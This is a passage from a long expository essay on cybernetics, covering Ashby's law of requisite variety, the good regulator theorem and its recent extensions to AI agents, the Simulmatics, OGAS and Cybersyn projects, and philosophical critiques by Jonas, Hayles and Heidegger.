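A lender deals with thousands of people in different circumstances but has only a few possible responses, such as refusing an applicant or changing the interest rate. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out what a controller can achieve when it has fewer responses than there are situations to face. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) used the word "variety" for the number of distinct states a system can be in, and argued that a good regulator stops outside variety from reaching what it regulates. In a well air-conditioned room, for example, nobody can tell from the temperature whether it is hot outside. A tortoise's shell blocks many kinds of blows, while a fencer without armour has to watch each thrust and parry it differently.

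### Requisite variety

One example, not from Ashby, is a heater that has to cope with nine kinds of night. Without heating, the room would be between 1 and 9 degrees colder than its owner wants. The heater has three settings, which add 2, 5 or 8 degrees. The table gives the difference from the desired temperature, with the best result for each night in bold.

| Drop without heating | Heater adds 2° | Heater adds 5° | Heater adds 8° |
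|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | **+1** | +4 | +7 |
| 2° | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 3° | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 4° | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| 5° | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 6° | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 7° | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| 8° | −6 | −3 | **0** |
| 9° | −7 | −4 | **−1** |

The owner can keep the room within a degree of the target, but no strategy can leave fewer than three outcomes. Every outcome within a column is different, so any one setting produces a given outcome on only one kind of night. Three settings can produce it on at most three kinds of night, so nine kinds of night must lead to at least three outcomes. Ashby proved the general rule, which he called the law of requisite variety. If no column repeats an outcome, the number of outcomes can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. This heater would need nine settings to hold the room at exactly one temperature.

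In bits, variety is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states, so the division becomes a subtraction. The nights have 3.170 bits of variety and the settings have 1.585, which leaves at least 1.585 bits in the outcomes. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for passive protection such as the tortoise's shell:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

E stands for the outcomes, D for the disturbances, R for the responses and K for the variety that the protection absorbs. If thicker walls reduced the nine possible drops in temperature to three, K would be 1.585 bits, and three suitable settings could keep the room's temperature steady.

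A regulator also needs information. Another entry on the same site, *Law of Requisite Variety*, includes a reading of the law in which the information available limits anyone's ability to select appropriately. A heater with nine settings can do no better than one with three if its thermometer can only distinguish mild, cold and bitter nights.

The law gives a minimum number of outcomes, which a regulator may not be able to reach. Ashby's own example also has nine disturbances and three responses, but he filled the table with letters in no convenient order. Checking the rows shows that even the best strategy leaves five outcomes. The law also fails if a column repeats an outcome. In another of his tables, with five disturbances and four responses, one response gives the desired result against four of the disturbances, so the regulator needs only two responses to get that result every time.

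The law also doesn't measure how bad the outcomes are, so three temperatures within a degree of the target count the same as three disasters. Someone has to decide which differences to count, which is easy for a heater but hard for a society. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* calls the law a very simple theorem with "truly profound consequences". Some of Ashby's admirers, including Stafford Beer, who used the idea in Chile, applied it to whole organisations and economies. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, considers such applications "more art than science", which seems fair unless the person applying the law can say what the rows and columns are.

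### Does a good regulator need a model?

Ashby later worked at the University of Illinois, where he and the engineer Roger Conant tried to prove a stronger claim, given in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", and concluded that the brain must model its surroundings because it regulates the body's survival.

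They measured a regulator's success by how low it could bring the entropy of the outcomes. Suppose a heater sometimes leaves the room warm and sometimes cool on the same kind of night, and each outcome happens half the time over all nights. The entropy is then 1 bit. If the heater leaves the room warm more often on that kind of night, so that the overall split becomes 60 to 40, the entropy falls to 0.97 bits. A regulator that produces different outcomes in the same state can always lower the entropy by producing one of them more often, so the best regulator must produce only one outcome in each state. If two responses would produce that outcome, choosing between them at random is needlessly complicated, so the simplest of the best regulators has one fixed response to each state of the system.

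Conant and Ashby used the word "model" to mean only that fixed rule. The heater's rule is to add 2 degrees for the three smallest drops, 5 for the next three and 8 for the rest. This counts as a model of the weather, though nobody could use it to forecast tomorrow's. A regulator that always did the same thing would count too, if that worked best. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some equally successful regulators are not models even in this sense. They also noticed that adjusting the definitions could make almost any claim like theirs true.

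*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* says that the theorem's original paper has been cited more than 1,700 times and makes misleading claims. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the original may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He noted that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the exact state of the system, so the regulator doesn't have to work it out.

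Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which a regulator does need a model. Suppose a doctor examines a patient in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague on the night shift (the example is not his). If the colleague will have to decide only whether to give one drug, "yes" or "no" is enough. But if she may face many different decisions, the shortest note that lets her make the best choice every time has to tell her how likely each illness is. In general, a regulator has to store a set of probabilities about the system if four conditions hold:

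- It must make the best possible decisions.
- It receives some information early and some later.
- It must store as little as possible in between.
- The later information can present it with enough different decisions that any difference in the probabilities would matter to at least one of them.

*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* removes a different restriction by allowing the outcome to depend partly on chance, even when the system's state and the response are fixed.

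The 1970 paper makes a sounder point about feedback: a regulator that corrects errors can act only after an error occurs, so some variation always gets through. Conant and Ashby gave the example of a cow, whose brain triggers more heat production when its blood cools. But if someone blows icy air past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its temperature rises without falling first. They called error correction "primitive and demonstrably inferior" to acting on the cause of a disturbance. But a regulator can act on a cause only if it can detect that cause, and feedback also works against causes that nobody has identified, such as the sand in Wiener's gun.

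### What a capable agent must have learned

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to prove the slogan's claim for agents, meaning systems that choose actions to reach goals. Richens and Everitt (2024) showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent still decides nearly as well as possible after any of a large set of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

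They offer this as "a more precise, causal good regulator theorem", but it doesn't yet cover regulation, because they assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the part of the environment that determines its success. This assumption fits a doctor making a diagnosis but not a heater. They expect further work could remove it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that do change their surroundings. It defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each next state is, given the present state and the action. Other researchers use the term more loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among the term's meanings.

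Their method of recovering the model resembles offering someone a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a door that sometimes sticks. An experimenter lets it choose one of two goals for its next 100 attempts, either that the door opens at most 40 times or that it opens more than 40 times. A capable robot will choose the likelier goal. The experimenter repeats the offer with other numbers and can estimate how often the door opens from the number at which the robot's choice switches. This works even if the designers never built a model into the robot.

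If the true probability is *p*, the estimate is off by at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall short of the best possible. For a door that opens half the time and an agent that achieves at least 90% of the best success rate, the error is at most 0.24 with goals of 11 steps, 0.075 with 101 steps and 0.024 with 1,001 steps. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Those agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

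The result doesn't apply to every agent. Richens and colleagues proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent that aims only at the immediate result of its next action, and concluded that such an agent doesn't need one. Their main proof assumed an agent that sees its whole environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both assumptions, though the recovered model is less accurate for agents that act partly at random. The proofs show that a model can be recovered from an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

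Richens and colleagues point out that training an agent to pursue a wide range of long-term goals must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. The world of Dubarle's governing machine would be a whole society. Richens and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the probabilities never change, but Wiener denied that this was true of economies.

### Seeing only part of the circuit

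Gregory Bateson, the anthropologist from the Macy conferences, thought purpose itself was part of the problem. In "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", a 1967 London lecture, he described bodies, societies and forests as networks of circuits, in which the effects of an action eventually come back to where they started. A person with a purpose notices mainly what helps to achieve it, so he sees the arc of steps that leads to his goal and misses the rest of the circuit. Bateson thought that acting on this partial view upsets the balance of the whole, and that modern technology lets people upset it much more.

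Bateson's example was medicine. Doctors want to get rid of polio, so they put money and effort into it until somebody finds a vaccine, and then they move on to cancer. He said that medicine ends up as a "bag of tricks", many of them very useful, with little knowledge of the body as a whole. The example is evidence that medical knowledge is scattered, but not that this does damage. The polio vaccine prevented a great deal of paralysis, and any harm it did to some larger balance is hard to find.

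A calculation based on work the mathematician Vito Volterra published in the 1920s supports Bateson better. Suppose half the ladybirds in a field die each week, and each ladybird produces one young for every 1,000 aphids there. Ladybird births match deaths when there are about 500 aphids, so that is the long-run average in Volterra's model. A farmer then starts using a spray that kills another 10% of the ladybirds and 10% of the aphids each week. The ladybirds now need 600 aphids to keep up their numbers. As long as the spray doesn't wipe out the aphids, their average number rises by a fifth. The farmer has overlooked that the spray also kills the insects that eat aphids.

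Volterra discovered this through purposeful reasoning, so one remedy for seeing only an arc of a circuit is to study more of the circuit. Bateson recommended humility on scientific rather than moral grounds, arguing that a part can never control the whole. That claim is too sweeping, since a thermostat is a small part of a house and controls its temperature well. Ashby's law supports the narrower claim that a part with few responses may hold a few things steady but can't control everything.

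### Machines with a history

Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist who edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, ran the laboratory at Illinois where Ashby worked. He called a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output. Suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B, and a light that turns red or green. If the machine is trivial, each button always gives the same colour, either red or green, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible machines, and pressing each button once shows which one it is.

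A non-trivial machine has internal states that the inputs can change, so its response depends on what has happened to it before. Here is one with two states:

| Present state | Button | Light | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Red | 2 |
| 1 | B | Green | 1 |
| 2 | A | Green | 1 |
| 2 | B | Red | 2 |

If the machine starts in state 1, someone who presses only B will see green every time and may conclude that the machine is trivial. But after one press of A, B gives red. Each of the table's four rows has four possibilities, since either light can go with either next state, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible tables. Some of these describe machines that behave alike. In 64 of the 256 tables, the light doesn't depend on the state, so those machines behave like trivial ones.

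The number of possible tables grows very quickly. With ten internal states there are 20²⁰, or about 10²⁶, and a computer checking a billion a second would take more than three billion years to check them all. Von Foerster concluded that an observer cannot in practice work out such a machine from its behaviour, even though its designer can describe it completely.

The counting doesn't fully justify that conclusion. Each press of a button rules out a large share of the tables, so an observer doesn't have to check them one at a time. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that a finite series of experiments can identify a machine if the observer knows how many states it has and can move it from any state to any other. People are harder to identify because nobody can count their internal states or return them to an earlier one. But a forecaster may not need the table, just as one can predict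 Ruth's morning coffee without a complete description of her brain.

### The observer inside the system

In the 1970s von Foerster distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems, which he called second-order cybernetics. An economist who studies a market is part of it and may change it, as Wiener had warned, whereas an engineer who adjusts a heater can treat herself as standing outside it. Second-order cybernetics therefore also studies the observer, including the observer's purposes and choice of what to count. Margaret Mead had similarly urged cyberneticians in the late 1960s to apply their ideas to their own professional society.

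In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defined a good regulator relative to an observer, who decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, and which states count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the agent and environment together never leave those good states. They proved that an observer can describe every such agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as it receives information.

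The beliefs an observer attributes to a system may be trivial. An observer can credit a doorstop with the belief that the door is somewhere acceptable, but there is little reason to take this belief seriously because it never changes. A detective's beliefs, by contrast, change as he questions witnesses and eliminates suspects. Virgo and colleagues don't consider the observer's choices arbitrary, because the system's behaviour has to fit the description. But more than one description may fit. An official might describe a welfare office as regulating poverty, while a claimant describes it as regulating claimants, and the office's records might be consistent with both.

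Von Foerster argued that if observers choose how to describe a system they belong to, the facts don't fully determine the description, and the observers share moral responsibility for what follows from it. His rule was "Act always so as to increase the number of choices." The rule is hard to apply by counting, because someone has to judge whose choices matter and which are worth having. A shop that stocks ten more kinds of soap adds choices that hardly matter, and a factory that is free to dump waste in a river takes choices away from people downstream.

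### Cutting people's variety

No ruler has enough responses or a good enough model to control everything about a society, which is reassuring. But under Ashby's formula, a ruler can gain control either by adding responses or by reducing disturbances, and the arithmetic is the same for both. An official with three responses to nine kinds of behaviour may gain as much control over the outcome by stopping six of those kinds altogether as by acquiring six more responses.

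Stopping them usually takes variety too, because people find ways around a ban, as Dubarle's merchants could by hiding their grain. But some crude measures don't need it. A curfew that people obey keeps everyone at home in the evening, whatever they had planned, so one response gives the same outcome against many disturbances. Ashby had to exclude this case to prove his law, so the law doesn't limit such measures.

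Von Foerster worried about a gentler method, schooling. He thought schools trivialised children by training them to give predictable answers, and that examinations, which ask only questions whose answers the examiner already knows, measured how far the training had gone. In his example, a child who says two times two is "green" will soon learn to answer "four". The example also works against him, because a child who can multiply will have more choices later. By his own rule, a school does harm only if the predictability it teaches leaves its pupils with fewer choices.

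Most rulers don't want to control everything. A government that wants taxes paid and strikes prevented can ignore most of what people do, so the variety of their private lives hardly hinders it. Variety in people's behavior limits a ruler's power mainly when it affects something the ruler wants and no single order can suppress it.

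## What happened when campaigns and governments tried it?

In 1959 the New York businessman Edward Greenfield founded the Simulmatics Corporation to use computers to answer questions such as whether a campaign speech would win more votes than it lost. Democratic supporters paid the company to study the 1960 presidential election. Two of its researchers, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the psychologist Robert Abelson, described the work in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961), an article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*. In 1964 they published a book about the project with Samuel Popkin.

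### Sorting voters into 480 types

The researchers began with polls of more than 100,000 people, taken since 1952. They sorted these people into 480 types by characteristics such as region, size of town, sex, race, income, party and religion. One type, for example, was low-income Catholic women who lived in big eastern cities and supported the Democrats. They also sorted the questions into 52 groups by issue. For each type and issue, the computer stored how many people were for, against or undecided.

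To simulate a state, they estimated how many voters of each type lived there. They assumed that voters of one type held the same views throughout a region, so the simulated Maine and New York differed only in their mix of types.

In August 1960 the researchers simulated what would happen if the quarrel over John F. Kennedy's Catholicism became bitter. They wrote rules for each combination of religion and party. For instance, Protestant Democrats who objected to a Catholic president would desert Kennedy, and some Catholic Republicans would support him. The computer did not learn these rules from data, so the result depended on their judgement.

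Suppose that 40% of a state's voters are Protestant Democrats and 15% of them desert, which costs Kennedy 6 points. If 10% are Catholic Republicans and a third of them join him, he gains 3.3 points, for a net loss of 2.7. In a state with half as many Protestant Democrats and twice as many Catholic Republicans, the same rules give him a net gain of 3.7. (The figures are invented.)

Across 32 states outside the South, the simulated results had a correlation of 0.82 with Kennedy's actual share of the vote, so the simulation could account for about two thirds of the variation between those states. This is impressive for a simulation based on polls that were about two years old or older. But correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors. A simulation that gave Kennedy exactly ten points too many in every state would have a perfect correlation of 1.

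The simulation was also much less precise for individual types than for totals. If 100,000 people were divided equally among the types, each type would have about 208 people. If only a tenth of them had answered a particular question, each type would have about 21 answers, with a margin of error of about 21 percentage points either way. The margin for all 10,000 answers together would be about one point. Grouping similar questions helped, but the simulation was still far from showing what a low-income Catholic woman in Boston thought.

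The company advised Kennedy to confront the religious issue openly, because he had already lost most of the votes he would lose to prejudice. He did so on 12 September, in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston. But he had also discussed his religion openly during the West Virginia primary that spring, before the August simulation, so it is hard to credit the computer with the idea. His press secretary, Pierre Salinger, denied that the campaign had used the machine at all, but he had a reason to, since no new president would want people to think a computer had won him the election.

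The political scientist Harold Lasswell called the project the A-bomb of the social sciences. In 1964 Eugene Burdick published *The 480*, a novel named after the voter types, in which political operators use such a machine to sell a candidate. The historian Jill Lepore, in *If Then* (2020), treats Simulmatics as a forerunner of today's data-driven politics, but also describes a company that promised more than it could do and went bankrupt in 1970. Both judgements seem right. Researchers now simulate voters with language models, but the evidence from 1960 does not show that the method changed the election result.

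### A computer network for the Soviet economy

The Soviet government had much more power over its economy than Kennedy had over voters, but its press at first condemned cybernetics. According to *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (Gerovitch, 2015), a journalist began the attacks in 1950, and he seems to have learned all he knew about the subject from an issue of *Time*. Libraries withdrew Wiener's book, so later critics copied earlier ones. Critics called cybernetics a false science and a dangerous weapon. Meanwhile, the armed forces built computers, and their engineers avoided suspicious words, saying "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information".

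After Stalin's death in 1953, scientists with military reputations defended cybernetics in public, and by 1961 the Communist Party's programme gave it a leading role in building communism. Economists began to describe the whole economy as a system of feedback loops. If factories reported their output and stocks to linked computer centres, planners could correct shortages without waiting for the next plan.

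Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, proposed in 1959 that civilian planners share a network with the military. The army refused because it did not want to share information with civilians, according to the Longterm Wiki. Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kiev, then designed a larger network, known by its Russian initials as OGAS. Its three levels were to be a main centre in Moscow, up to 200 centres in other cities and up to 20,000 local terminals.

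OGAS would have kept the state plan rather than replacing it with market prices. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes computer models that would "predict equilibria before they happen", so that planners could match supply and demand in advance. Glushkov, who was also interested in electronic money, expected OGAS to save five times the investment over 15 years.

### The alarm in Washington

American officials took these ambitions for a programme already under way. Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009) reports that the CIA set up a branch to study Soviet cybernetics. On 15 October 1962 the branch's head, John Ford, spoke to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other senior officials at the defence secretary's home. He was warning them of a Soviet strategy based on cybernetics when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

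Their interest continued despite the missile crisis. Five days later, Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote to Robert Kennedy that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries run by feedback and self-teaching computers. If America kept neglecting cybernetics, he concluded, "we are finished".

The president asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to set up a panel of experts. One member, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought Soviet mathematical planning amounted to no more than what American companies, taken together, were already doing. The Soviets were collecting a lot of economic data, but he said nobody had worked out how to use it well. Herbert Simon, who wrote the 1954 article on election forecasts, also worked with the panel. He recalled telling Wiesner that the CIA's document was "a fairy story". Simon noted that a more frightening report would have brought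 American research on artificial intelligence all the money it could use, so the panel had no financial motive to be dismissive.

CIA analysts kept issuing warnings after the panel stopped meeting. In 1964 they reported that architects were drawing up plans for a national information centre in Moscow. The institute developing the system had no computer and no building of its own, and its staff worked in a few crowded rooms. In 1967 it received its first computer, a slow and unreliable machine that it had to install in a local school. Its first network consisted of two computers. In 1966 the CIA had counted 350 Soviet computer centres that might become part of a national network, but they rarely had more than one machine, and none belonged to a network.

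The analysts had mistaken what enthusiasts published for what the government was doing. Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964 to see for himself, and the only modern automated factory he could find was a champagne bottling plant.

### Why rival ministries stopped it

A shortage of computers only partly explains why OGAS failed. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) argues that the main obstacle was political, because Soviet engineers had overcome harder technical problems in building nuclear weapons and spacecraft. Those projects show that the state could find money and talent for what it valued most. But an economic network, unlike a rocket programme, required thousands of managers to report honestly on themselves, a difficulty that had little to do with engineering.

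Glushkov presented his plan to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, on 1 October 1970. The New East Digital Archive says the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had promised to support it, but neither attended. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw OGAS as a threat to his ministry because the rival Central Statistical Administration would have run the system. The Politburo refused to fund a national network, and the party congress of 1971 endorsed only local information systems.

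Peters argues in *How Not to Network a Nation* that, contrary to the usual picture of the Cold War, well-managed state subsidies and cooperation between researchers produced the American network ARPANET, while competition between self-interested institutions defeated the Soviet one. But ARPANET had a much smaller aim, which was at first to let research groups share computers. It therefore threatened fewer people, so the comparison is not a clean test of the two countries' systems.

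In the 1970s each Soviet ministry built its own computer system, incompatible with the others. Gerovitch says the number of documents circulating in the economy rose from about 4 billion a year in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s. The second figure comes to about eight a day per person, so it is best taken as a rough guess. He also gives the example of a factory manager who had to collect more than 60 signatures to produce an ordinary flat iron.

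Officials also distorted the figures they sent upwards. If a workshop makes 100 irons, and the workshop, the factory and the regional office each add 5% to the figure they pass on, the ministry will record almost 116. A faster network would deliver the same inflated figure sooner. If planners knew that everyone always added 5%, they could correct for it, but managers who noticed the correction could start adding 10%.

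According to a declassified CIA report on Soviet factory computing, senior managers might worry that spreading computers around would weaken their control, while junior managers might worry that it would strengthen central control. Closely linked systems would also make mistakes harder to hide. Soviet managers therefore had good reasons not to send honest reports, and Wiener had warned that leaders who don't get such reports will be badly informed.

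### Chile's telex network

President Salvador Allende of Chile, a socialist elected in 1970, was bringing industry under state ownership. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and it was struggling to manage them. In July of that year Fernando Flores, an engineer in the government, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer asking for help. Beer had read *Cybernetics* in 1950 while working in the steel industry and had applied its ideas to companies ever since. He replied that he would give up any of his other contracts to help.

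In *Project Cybersyn*, the historian Medina describes a design with four parts: a communications network, forecasting software called Cyberstride, an economic simulator and an operations room. Beer could get time on only one large computer, so he planned to connect the factories to it by telex, a system for sending typed messages. The national telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage.

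Engineers visited each factory and chose about five figures to track, such as output or the use of raw materials, and included the share of workers absent as a measure of unrest. Factories sent in their figures once a day. Cyberstride filtered out normal variation and estimated whether an unusual figure was a one-off, a sudden lasting shift or the start of a trend.

It used Bayesian forecasting, which revises the probability of each explanation as new figures arrive. In a simplified example that is not from the project, a factory's output drops sharply, and in past records nine in ten such drops were accidents. The probability of a lasting change starts at 10%. Output has a 5% chance of being low again the next day after an accident, and a 95% chance after a lasting change. The probability of a lasting change therefore rises to 68% after a second low day and 98% after a third. If the government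 acts on the first drop, it will usually be responding to an accident, but waiting for the third low day delays its response to a lasting change by two days.

Officials could deal with only a few problems at once, so the figures had to be filtered. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes this difficulty. A hundred factories sending five figures each would produce 500 figures a day. Even if only 1% of the normal figures looked unusual, officials would face about five false alarms a day.

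### The October strike

The project had its greatest effect through the telex machines rather than the forecasts. In October 1972 thousands of truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt and prepare the way for a coup. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and where fuel and food were running short. Beer estimated that it carried 2,000 messages a day. *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014) reports an official's recollection that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 drivers.

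The government survived, and Medina concludes that the network helped. But her evidence comes largely from people who worked on the project or in the government, and Allende also had to bring three senior military officers into his cabinet, so nobody can say how much difference the messages made. Still, they had clear practical value, because a driver who knows that a road is blocked can take another one without needing a forecast.

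After the strike, officials used the network to produce a daily report on the economy from figures a few days old. Earlier statistics had taken six months. By May 1973 about 27% of the nationalised firms had joined the system to some extent, and those firms earned half of the sector's income.

The other parts achieved less. The economic simulator's first tests were disappointing, which the team blamed on out-of-date statistics, and it remained experimental. The operations room, with seven chairs facing inwards and screens on the walls, became the symbol of the project but never went into service. Flores concluded that the system could not deal with inflation, falling copper prices or the threat of violence. During a second truck strike in August 1973, the network still helped officials find trucks and open roads, but it could not stop attacks on the trucks. On 11 September the armed forces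 overthrew the government, and Allende died. The officers dismantled the operations room after trying and failing to understand the system.

### Freedom with a time limit

Beer claimed that his design protected workers and factories from central control. If Cyberstride detected a problem, it was to alert the factory's own manager first. If the factory failed to correct the problem within an agreed time, the warning would go to the next level of management, and so on upwards. Beer called setting these times "designing freedom". He also wanted workers to build the models of their factories, and said there was "no-one better qualified to model a plant" than a man who spent his life working in it.

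This would have given factories real independence in their daily work, but they had only a limited time to solve a problem alone, and others helped set that limit. Fifth Estate's *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, an anarchist review of Medina's book, calls the design a trick that lets people do as they wish provided the state can easily neutralise what they do. That is too harsh on a system for running factories, because a steel mill's customers suffer if it stops delivering. It is a fairer objection to Beer's broader claim that he was handing power to the people.

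In practice, the system departed further from the claim. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results straight to the state development agency without alerting the factory manager first. Engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with management, and most workers never learned that the system existed. One member of the team wrote to Beer in 1973 that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the central idea. Managers accepted the tools because the tools made the old way of managing more efficient. In at least one exception, workers at a firm making electrical equipment used the production figures to argue for bonuses.

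In January 1973 the Chilean magazine *Ercilla* ran an article on "Mr Beer's Big Brother", and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* announced that the government was controlling people by computer. Two British magazines, *New Scientist* and *Science for People*, also published criticism that the system was too centralised. The claim that it controlled people greatly exaggerated what the machines could do. The system received a few figures a day from each factory, and it measured unrest by counting absent workers without identifying them.

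The critics had a better case about what the system might become. Beer feared that a government could take his inventions apart and use the pieces for oppression, and in 1973 the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. He also proposed meters in people's homes that would let them signal approval or disapproval of political speeches on television. He meant this to make the government more responsive, but if the signals could be traced to particular homes, the government could also learn who disapproved. Chile never installed the meters as a national system.

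### Where the attempts failed

The three attempts had different weak points:

| Attempt | Prediction | Data | Institutions and politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulmatics | Matched the pattern of the vote across states fairly well | Old polls, with few answers from each type on any one question | The campaign was free to ignore the advice |
| OGAS | Never tested on the national economy | Officials withheld and distorted figures | Ministries defended their power, and the Politburo refused the money |
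| Cybersyn | Software worked in early trials, but the simulator did poorly | Daily figures from about a quarter of nationalised firms | Strikes and then a coup |

None of these projects failed because of bad forecasts. OGAS and most of Cybersyn never got far enough for their forecasts to be tested on a large scale, so we cannot tell from them whether a computer could have predicted a national economy. They do show that a government needs cooperation before it can try. Soviet managers altered their reports, which supports Dubarle's doubts about his governing machine, though they did so to protect themselves from their superiors rather than in response to a forecast.

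The largest fears were the least accurate. Soviet computers were not about to run whole industries by 1970, and American candidates could not steer voters by type with a few dozen answers from each. Nobody built Glushkov's electronic money, but it might have given the state a record of each person's purchases, which would have been closer to the surveillance Orwell described than anything in Chile.

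The evidence better supports Wiener's narrower fear, that people in power would use the new techniques to strengthen their own position. Soviet ministries used computers to protect their authority, and Chilean managers took the parts of Beer's system that suited them. But the gain in power was limited. The ministries could hide their figures from rivals, but they still had to plan with figures their own subordinates had distorted.

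## What did philosophers think cybernetic control would do to people?

Managers and ministers mostly asked whether their cybernetic systems would work, but several philosophers asked what would happen to people if they did. These philosophers were attacking the belief, described in USC's *Cybernetic Utopias* (2025), that one framework could explain a cell, a machine, a person, a city or a society. They had different objections to it, which readers often treat as the same.

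Suppose an employer's computer predicts that a clerk, Tom, will leave within a year. Tom may object that the prediction is false, because he has no plans to go. He may also object that, true or not, it is degrading for the firm to sort him by his odds of leaving without asking him. Or he may object that the prediction narrows his future, because the firm stops training him and leaving becomes the only sensible thing to do. The firm can use its records to check whether the prediction was false, but not whether the treatment was degrading. And if Tom leaves because the firm narrowed his future, the records will make the computer look accurate.

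### A torpedo with nothing to lose

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher, attacked the cybernetic account of purpose in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had published that account ten years earlier. Under it, a homing torpedo behaves purposefully because signals from the target ship correct its course. Jonas answered that the torpedo has no purpose of its own and only serves that of the people who fired it, as a hammer serves the carpenter's.

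Jonas didn't think better sensors would change this. A hungry dog that smells meat (not Jonas's example) also connects perception with movement, but through appetite, which it has because a living body must keep taking in material or die. The dog therefore has something to lose. A torpedo loses nothing by missing its target, and hitting the target destroys it.

Jonas found the same gap in Wiener's view that communication holds a society together. He wrote that "no emptier notion of society has ever been propounded," because Wiener's notion left out what the messages were about and why anyone should want them.

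The cyberneticians' best reply is that they set out only to describe behaviour. A torpedo passes their test for feedback whether or not it cares about hitting its target, and a captain can try to dodge it without knowing whether it does. But the 1943 essay had defended the idea of purpose with the example of a person who decides to drink a glass of water. Jonas could fairly say that the cyberneticians took the idea from human experience and then kept the word while leaving out the experience. Their reply justifies their classification as a tool for engineers, but it doesn't show that they had explained purpose.

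Philosophers of biology have since looked for a middle position. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) starts from the way a living thing's parts maintain one another. The heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body maintains the heart. The torpedo still fails on this account because its parts don't maintain one another, which an outside observer can check without asking what anything feels. A machine that had to rebuild itself from materials in its surroundings might pass.

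Jonas's argument helps Tom less than he might expect. It shows that a description can leave out what matters to someone, but forecasts based on that description may still be accurate.

In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles traced a related omission. Shannon and Wiener had defined information so that its quantity didn't depend on what carried it or what it meant to the person receiving it. That suited telephone engineers, who had to transmit messages whatever their content. Hayles argued that the Macy conferences helped to extend this idea to people, until it seemed natural to think of a person as a pattern that happens to be in a body. Wiener wrote that we are "patterns that perpetuate themselves", and he thought that only technical difficulties prevented us from sending a man by telegraph.

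MacKay had offered the conferences another definition of information, which measured it by the change it makes in whoever receives it. If a test is equally likely to be positive or negative, the result carries one bit for the patient and the clerk who files it alike, but it may change the patient's life. Hayles thought MacKay's definition lost out largely because such changes are hard to measure.

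Shannon said openly that meaning was irrelevant to the engineering problem, which limits his theory's scope without denying that meaning exists. Wiener's treatment of Maxwell's demon depended on information always requiring physical resources. Neither man had forgotten matter, so Hayles's warning applies better to people who forget the theory's limits and treat a file about a person as if it were the person. Hayles also didn't want to return to the older picture of a self-contained individual. In *Bacteria to AI* (2025), she counts both living cells and some computers as capable of cognition, whereas Jonas would have accepted only the cells.

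### Steering without a steersman

Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher who had taught Jonas, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* in September 1966 that cybernetics had taken the place of philosophy. He gave the interview on condition that it appear only after his death, and the magazine published it in May 1976.

Heidegger had given his reasons in a talk of October 1965, published in English as *On the Question Concerning the Determination of the Matter for Thinking* (Heidegger, 2010). He argued that philosophy had broken up into separate sciences such as psychology and sociology, and that cybernetics was reuniting them by presenting whatever each one studied as a process of steering and information. Scientists would then judge a concept by the results of applying it and stop asking what the thing itself was. In a 1964 lecture, printed in *GA14*, volume 14 of his collected works, he had also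 said that cybernetics turns language into an exchange of news.

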